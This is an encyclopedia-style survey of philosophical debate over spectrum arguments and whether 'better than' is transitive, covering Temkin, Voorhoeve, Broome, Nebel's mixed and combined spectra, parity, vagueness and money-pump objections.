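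Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) return to the proposal in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*. Its plausibility depends on how strong a claim it has to protect. Suppose the claim is that no duration of mild pain is as bad as torture. If making the milder pain ten or a thousand times as long at each step were enough to make it clearly worse than the sharper one, the argument would still work. There must therefore be a step at which a slightly milder pain never becomes worse than the sharper one, however long it lasts. This is hard to believe of two pains that are almost alike. Handfield's own version is easier to defend because it fixes the durations.

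Temkin can also divide the series more finely, so that each step seems harder to doubt. Handfield admits that he cannot say where the gaps are, but replies that Temkin cannot say which three lives violate transitivity either. The gaps are also compatible with the like-comparability principle, since at least one of the supposed equalities in the version with ties would be false.

### Explaining the intuitions away

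Voorhoeve argues that at least one of these judgments is unreliable, because people are bad at comparing options that differ in two respects. He does not say which judgment is wrong. When two options are alike in one respect, people focus on the other. Neighbouring lives have almost the same intensity of pain, so people give too much weight to duration. The first and last lives differ enormously in intensity, so people focus on that instead, and other studies find that people give surprisingly little weight to how long a painful episode lasts. Together, these two tendencies would produce the cycle even if "better than" were transitive.

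Temkin challenges Voorhoeve to find a step he would reject. He asks whether Voorhoeve would really choose four years of pain at −596 over two years at −597, on a scale where a larger negative number is a worse pain. Voorhoeve answers that a series with such small steps would outlast any life. Starting from two years, 33 doublings give more than 17 billion years, longer than the age of the universe, and a series on Temkin's scale would need hundreds. Voorhoeve also doubts that a person could have a self-interested concern about such a distant future, because someone who changed at the normal human rate would eventually have too little in common with their earlier self to count as the same person.

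Temkin has suggested a much shorter series. Seven steps of two inches lead from a very short man to a very tall one, and if seven small steps could also lead from torture to a mosquito bite, doubling the duration each time would turn one year into only 128 years. Voorhoeve points out that nothing supports the analogy with height. A series of seven steps fits into something close to a human life, but each step is a large drop in pain, so it is no longer obvious that the longer pain is always worse.

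Horta (2014), in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, argues that the example is confused because mosquito bites come and go, so the last life differs from the first in how its pain is spread out as well as in intensity and duration. This spacing matters because a whole year of torture seems worse than five seconds of it every five years, even if the total is the same. Horta recommends ending the series with a faint but continuous pain instead.

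Horta also describes a series in the opposite direction. It goes from a month of very mild pain to three weeks of moderate pain, then two weeks of much worse pain, and finally a single second of agony. Each stage seems worse than the last, but many people would prefer the second of agony to the month of mild pain. Horta concludes that intuitions about pain are inconsistent, and that this is a reason to doubt that they track moral facts. But inconsistency alone does not show which intuition to give up, and much of the support for transitivity also comes from intuition.

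### Giving up transitivity

The remaining option is to accept the cycle. The traditional objection is the money pump. Someone who faces the mosquito bites at the end of Handfield's list can pay a dollar to swap them for the previous item, a shorter and slightly sharper pain that they consider better. Eleven such trades lead to torture. For a twelfth dollar, they can swap the torture for the mosquito bites, which they also consider better, and end up where they started but twelve dollars poorer.

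Temkin replies that this shows only that it would be irrational to keep acting on such preferences, and that someone who also wants their life to go well will stop. Always taking whichever option is better at the moment is a bad policy, since nobody who followed it would accept a short-term sacrifice such as giving up smoking. Stuart Rachels similarly denies that a rational agent must always choose what is better. Even Voorhoeve agrees that the money pump does not refute the critics of transitivity. But Handfield cites a proof by Wlodek Rabinowicz that some agents with cyclic preferences lose money even when they look ahead and work backwards from the last offer.

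Handfield has a more serious worry, which doesn't depend on trading or payments. It arises when someone must choose one item from the whole list. Every item is worse than some other, so a rule against choosing anything worse than an alternative forbids every choice. If the chooser concludes that all the options are equally reasonable and picks at random, they may end up with the torture. But the cycle depends on the judgment that torture is far worse than mosquito bites, and a theory that makes torture as reasonable a choice as any other fails to preserve that judgment.

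Horta looks for a rule that would pick a best option and finds that giving up transitivity does not help. Always minimising duration would select the torture, and always minimising intensity would select the faintest pain, but either rule rejects one of the Standard Views. A rule could instead select an option in the middle. That option would have to be better than both its neighbours, but the reason for preferring it to the longer neighbour is also a reason for preferring the shorter one to it. Temkin largely agrees that abandoning transitivity would not help anyone choose. He replies that an unwelcome conclusion may still be true, and that moral reasons can be real even when they conflict without resolution.

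Giving up only the like-comparability principle would do less damage. In the version with ties, the mildest life is equal to its neighbour and better than the torture. Someone can safely choose it as long as no life in the middle is better. A trader could still lead them from one equal life to the next for free, and then charge them to escape the torture, but the person can prevent this by refusing to swap equals. Giving up the principle does not solve Temkin's original problem, because the First Standard View makes each life in his series strictly better than the next.

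Temkin now calls his earlier claims that transitivity fails "too strong, and hence misleading". He thinks the series of lives shows only that transitivity and the two Standard Views cannot all be true, not which of them is false. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who lets one fall, cannot bear to lose it, and catches it by dropping another. He expects disagreement to last for years.

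Pummer argues that even the weaker position understates the case for transitivity. He thinks there is strong independent reason to reject the combination of the other premises, so their conflict with transitivity is not strong evidence against transitivity. Economists have mostly kept transitivity without hesitation. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) calls Temkin's view "highly unacceptable in economics", though the view it attributes to him is the earlier claim that transitivity should be abandoned.

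## Broome and Nebel on what "good", "bad" and "better" mean

John Broome thinks we can know that a betterness cycle is impossible without comparing torture with mosquito bites. In *Goodness is reducible to betterness* (1993), he calls the transitivity of "better than" "a fact of logic". He argues that the relation "Fer than" must be transitive for any property F, and that "better than" is the comparative of "good" just as "heavier than" is the comparative of "heavy". He also defends transitivity in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Weighing Lives* (2004).

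Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, support the claim with evidence from ordinary usage. Suppose a diner says that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but that the soup isn't better than the dessert. This sounds wrong, much as it would to say that the soup both is and isn't better than the salad. The reaction doesn't seem to depend on any view about value. In an example from Wheeler, someone invents the word "glof" and says, truly, that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred. A listener can conclude that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

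Dorr and colleagues also take "at least as F as" to be transitive for every F. The like-comparability principle follows from the transitivity of "at least as good as", so if they are right, the principle is part of the logic of comparatives too.

Dorr and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample, an artificial use of "more westerly" on which Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York than Istanbul, and Istanbul than Tokyo. They don't count this as a real comparative, because its meaning doesn't come from combining the meaning of "westerly" with the usual meaning of "more". They could say the same about Handfield's invented relation "more ertnog than", which also produces cycles.

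But this answer also helps Temkin. According to Nebel, Temkin accepts that "better than" has a sense in which it is transitive as a matter of logic or language. But he thinks there is another sense, in which y is better than x if there is most reason to prefer y to x, and that "better than" in this sense need not be transitive. If English reserves the word "better" for transitive relations, Temkin can use another word for the relation he cares about, and whether that relation is transitive is still an open question. Dorr and colleagues agree with him that views like his are substantive. Their point is that disputes about logic can be substantive too, and they don't try to answer his counterexamples.

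Nebel objects that critics of transitivity use "better than" in their own premises, so they need to explain what it means. Temkin asked his audiences which of two pains would be "better" for them, and if the ordinary word is transitive, it isn't obvious that their answers are about some other relation. It seems Temkin could easily fix this by asking which pain people have more reason to prefer, since most would presumably answer the same way. In 2015, Temkin reassessed some of his responses to Broome but continued to challenge transitivity.

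### Does "better" change its meaning?

Another way to protect the logic of comparatives is to say that "better" means different things in different comparisons. In *Parity, Intransitivity, and a Context-Sensitive Degree Analysis of Gradability*, Benbaji proposes a context-sensitive account of comparatives on which Temkin's cases leave transitivity intact. In *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity*, Bosco (2020) argues that the way a comparative orders things is part of its meaning. If the ordering changes between two comparisons, the speaker may be using two different relations, in which case no single relation has failed to be transitive.

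However, different comparisons can depend on different factors without involving different relations. Bosco imagines someone who doesn't know the formula for volume and compares square-based prisms of the same height by the length of their bases, objects of the same material by weight, and waterproof objects by how much water they displace. "Has a greater volume than" is still one transitive relation, because all three tests track the same property. If goodness were like volume, the shifting factors of the Essentially Comparative View would not threaten transitivity. But on that view, there may be no independent fact about how good an outcome is, and so no single property that the different factors track.

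Temkin wouldn't count a change of meaning as a defense of transitivity. Bosco explains that Temkin calls a relation "nontransitive" if transitivity fails or if it can't apply because no single relation holds between all the alternatives. Either way, the car buyer who compares two models at a time can't safely discard the worse one.

### Nebel's mixed series

Nebel's own argument doesn't assume that "better than" is transitive. It uses two principles that connect "better" and "worse" with "good" and "bad":

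- **The Goodness Principle:** Anything better than a good thing is itself good.
- **The Badness Principle:** Anything worse than a bad thing is itself bad.

In the original spectrum arguments, the items in a series are either all good or all bad, so the two principles don't rule anything out. Nebel mixes good and bad experiences, in one version by adding three years of ecstasy to every life in a series of pains. The first life also has one year of agony, and he supposes that the ecstasy is just enough to make this life neutral overall. (Readers who disagree can change the durations.) The second life has two years of slightly milder pain, the third has four, and so on.

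By the fourth life, eight years of terrible pain seem to outweigh the ecstasy, so this life is bad. Each later life seems worse than the one before, so by the Badness Principle they are all bad, including the last, whose pain is only mild. But the first life seems worse than the last, so it must also be bad, although Nebel designed it to be neutral.

The version he finds most compelling, the "combined spectrum", varies the pleasure as well. It has 26 lives of equal length, and the rest of each life is neutral, perhaps because the person is unconscious.

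| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 × 2²⁵ years (about 100 million), mild | 1 year of agony |
| B | 3 × 2²⁴ years, slightly more intense than in A | 2 years, slightly less intense than in A |
| … | … | … |
| Y | 6 years, slightly less intense than in Z | 2²⁴ years, slightly more intense than in Z |
| Z | 3 years of ecstasy | 2²⁵ years (about 34 million), mild |

At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, and the pain becomes slightly less intense but lasts twice as long. Both changes seem to be for the worse. But Z seems better than A, since it has ecstasy instead of mild pleasure and mild pain instead of agony.

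Nebel calls people who accept all these comparisons "cyclists". They should also think that A is bad and Z is good. By their way of thinking, A is worse than a few minutes of mild pain, which would be bad, and Z is better than a few minutes of mild pleasure, which would be good. This leads to a contradiction:

1. A is bad.
2. B is worse than A, so by the Badness Principle B is bad.
3. C is worse than B, so C is bad, and after 25 such steps Z is bad.
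4. But Z is good.

Each step compares a life only with the one before it, and the argument never infers that C is worse than A.

The contradiction doesn't depend on these exact verdicts about A and Z. If one life in the series is bad, every later life is bad, including Z. A is worse than Z, so A is also bad, and so is every life after A. The Goodness Principle similarly implies that if one life is good, they all are. The lives in a cycle must therefore be all good, all bad, or all neither. Someone who thinks that enough mild pleasure can outweigh a year of agony might call A good and Z bad, but the cycle would still contain both good and bad lives.

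The mixed series also threatens a fallback position for critics of transitivity. If cycles occurred only among good outcomes or only among bad ones, people could still choose something good over something bad. But if the Goodness Principle is false, something good can be worse than something that isn't good. Parfit had worried that giving up transitivity would lead to scepticism about practical reasoning. Temkin noted the connection with Nebel's argument in 2014, citing an early version that Nebel wrote as a student.

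### Denying the two principles

Denying the Goodness Principle has an old precedent. In a passage that Nebel cites, Aristotle held that things that are not good can be preferable to things that are good.

Temkin argues against principles of this kind with an example about hair. Suppose a head has plenty of evenly spread hair, and each of a series of changes makes the spread slightly less even but adds many more hairs. Each change seems to make the head hairier. After enough of them, the head has a bald spot six inches across, and Temkin thinks it now counts as bald however many hairs surround the spot. He concludes that a head can be hairier than a hairy head without being hairy, because "hairy" and "hairier than" have different criteria. A tiny change in the pattern might determine whether a head is hairy, but it can't by itself determine which of two heads is hairier. "Tall" doesn't behave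 like this, because it depends only on height. "Good" and "bad" depend on several things, so they might behave like "hairy".

Nebel finds it hard to believe that the criteria could differ so much. If the number of hairs helps determine which head is hairier, it should also help determine whether a head is hairy. On Temkin's account, a barely noticeable change in the pattern can stop a head from being hairy no matter how many hairs are added with it, even though enough extra hairs would make the head hairier. People could stipulate that "hairy" means having at least a certain number of hairs and no bald spot above a certain size. But "hairier than" would not be the comparative of "hairy" in that sense, just as "odder than" is not the comparative of "odd" in mathematics.

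Nebel also appeals to a linguistic account of comparatives. On this account, the basketball player Muggsy Bogues is taller than a kindergartner called Sally because there is some comparison class in which he counts as tall and she doesn't. If Sally were tall relative to some class, and Bogues were taller than her but not tall relative to that class, then the account would imply that she was also taller than him.

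The Goodness Principle may not give a cyclist a new reason to accept transitivity. Broome thinks every claim about what is good is really a claim about what is better than what. For example, "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse. If "good" means "better than some standard S", the Goodness Principle becomes the claim that whenever x is better than S and y is better than x, y is better than S. This is an instance of transitivity, which the cyclist already rejects.

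Nebel also argues from reasons and desires, using Temkin's own sense of "better". Suppose x is good, so that people ought to want it, and y is better, so that they ought to prefer y to x. If the Goodness Principle is false, it may not be true that they ought to want y. Nebel grants that people can have cyclic preferences, and that there is decent evidence they often do. But he doesn't see how anyone could want x, prefer y to x, and still not want y.

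Nebel considers a possible parallel in belief. Someone might believe one thing, be more confident of a second, and yet not believe the second because more depends on being right about it. He replies that desire doesn't seem to work like this, since the stakes make no difference to whether someone wants something, apart from what they prefer.

The argument from desire has the same weakness as the argument from language. If wanting something means preferring it to what would otherwise happen, someone with cyclic preferences could prefer x to the status quo and y to x, but not y to the status quo. Nebel thinks desires and preferences are connected, but his argument would need a sense of "want" that isn't itself a preference.

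He also points out that a cyclist can't answer the argument just by rejecting the general principles. For each pair of neighbours in the combined spectrum, it seems plausible that if the earlier life is bad, the later one is too. The considerations that make the later life seem worse, such as the doubling of the pain, also support this claim. The cyclist would have to explain why those considerations are enough to show that the later life is worse, but not that it is bad if the earlier one is.

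### Doing without good and bad

A cyclist could keep both principles by denying that anything is good or bad. Denying this only of lives in the series wouldn't be enough. A month of moderate pain with nothing else is bad if anything is, and a cyclist would say that some lives in the series are worse than that. If the month is bad, then by the Badness Principle those lives are bad too.

Denying that the month is bad sounds absurd, but perhaps "good" and "bad" are like "tall" and "short". Nobody is tall absolutely, only compared with some group, such as kindergartners or basketball players. In 1927, the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart considered and rejected a similar view, on which pain is bad in the sense that it makes lives worse than they would otherwise be, but no life is bad in itself. But if someone's life contains nothing but undeserved suffering, the world is worse for it, and the natural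 explanation is that the life is bad.

Nebel argues that the analogy with "tall" would not help anyway. Even if the standard is fixed as a world with no sentient beings, some lives in the combined spectrum still seem better than it and others worse, while each life still seems worse than the one before. The principles then produce the same contradiction.

In earlier work, Nebel made the more radical proposal that the ranking of outcomes, and not only the line between good and bad, depends on a reference point. Nebel illustrates this with an example from Robert Adams. Before Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing, it was reasonable to hope for her sake that she would keep them. But a life with sight and hearing would have contained very little of what she came to care about, so in retrospect it may be reasonable not to wish that she had lived it. That life may be better from the earlier point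 of view but not from the later one.

If the reference point moves along the series with each comparison, the judgments don't conflict. But someone deciding whether to create a person with one of these lives can consider the whole series from a single neutral point of view. From there, A still seems bad, Z still seems good, and each step still seems to make things worse. A cyclist who is willing to give up one of these judgments could have rejected the original spectrum argument in the same way.

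### Gaps and vague boundaries

Nebel thinks the combined spectrum also defeats the reply that some neighbours in the series are incommensurable. He assumes they would have to be "on a par", since lives so similar are surely comparable in some way. His strengthened principles are that if only one of two comparable things is good, that one is better, and if only one is bad, that one is worse.

Suppose that A is bad and B is on a par with it. If B were not bad, the stronger principle would imply that B is better than A. But B is only on a par with A, so B is bad too. The same reasoning applies to each pair of neighbours down to Z, so every item in the series is bad, even if neighbours are on a par rather than equally good.

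But a defender of parity has reason to reject the stronger principles. Suppose the standard for a good life is an empty life, with no pleasure or pain, and that a life of great joy and great suffering is on a par with it. By the reasoning of the small-improvement argument, adding a little mild pleasure to the empty life makes it better than it was, but not better than the mixed life. The improved life is then good, since it is better than the standard, and the mixed life isn't good, even though the improved life isn't better than the mixed life. Anyone who accepts both parity and this definition of "good" should expect such cases, so Nebel's argument is weaker against parity than against cycles.

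In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome instead attributes the gaps to vagueness. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from bluish purple to pure red. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple is definitely less red, but some colours in between are borderline cases. He thinks supposedly incommensurable options are borderline cases of "better" in the same way. One of his reasons is that colours nearer pure red seem to come progressively closer to being redder than the orange. Vagueness explains this more easily than a zone in which every colour is definitely neither redder nor less red, though Broome does not regard this argument as conclusive.

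If the difficult steps in a spectrum are also vague, spectrum arguments may be versions of the sorites paradox. In the classic form of the paradox, someone with one dollar isn't rich, and one more dollar never makes a person rich, so a billionaire isn't rich. Nebel cites Mozaffar Qizilbash and Ryan Wasserman, who both compared spectrum arguments to the sorites in 2005.

Temkin rejects the comparison. In cases like the thousand cups of coffee, people are indifferent between neighbours because they can't tell them apart, but in a spectrum argument they can easily tell neighbouring pains apart and clearly prefer one to the other. Temkin attributes the cycle to the different scopes of his two Standard Views, and thinks vagueness has nothing to do with it.

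Nebel concedes that the original spectrum arguments don't have the simple structure of the argument about the billionaire, but the combined spectrum yields an argument that does:

1. Three years of ecstasy with 2²⁵ years of mild pain is not bad.
2. If n years of pleasure with m years of pain is not bad, then 2n years of slightly less intense pleasure with m/2 years of slightly more intense pain is not bad.
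3. So 3 × 2²⁵ years of mild pleasure with a year of agony is not bad.

The steps can be noticeable. "Bad" depends on several dimensions, and a small change in one seemingly shouldn't matter when another improves greatly. Nebel compares this to health. Slightly higher blood sugar shouldn't make a barely healthy person unhealthy if their blood pressure improves greatly. But after enough such changes, their blood sugar is so high that they are no longer healthy, however good everything else is.

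This answers Temkin's point about noticeable differences, but it doesn't show which step in the series is wrong. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with sorites arguments. Timothy Williamson thinks there is a precise boundary that nobody can know. Kit Fine's theory allows the claim about all the steps to be false without failing at any particular step. Nebel thinks any such solution could also apply to the claim that each life is worse than the one before. He is tentative about this and remains open to the alternative that enough mild discomfort could be worse than any period of agony, though he finds that hard to accept.

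### Ties and populations

Nebel's two principles are about what is better or worse, so they don't apply to ties. Dorr and colleagues defend a broader principle: anything at least as F as something that is F must be F too. This lets us test the like-comparability principle with a variation on Nebel's series. Suppose that, for each step, there are durations that make the two neighbouring lives exactly equally good. If A is bad, then B is equally bad and therefore bad, and so on down to Z. Someone who keeps all the ties, and still thinks that A is bad and Z is good, must say that two lives can be equally good although only one of them is bad, even if they give up the like-comparability principle.

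The population cases don't have this problem. Everyone in Temkin's populations IV, V and VI has a life well worth living, so all three can be good. IV can be equal to V, V equal to VI, and IV better than VI without anything good being equal to or worse than something that isn't good. The same is true of the version without ties, in which the three populations form a cycle. Broome's claim about comparatives would rule out both versions, but Nebel's argument rules out neither.
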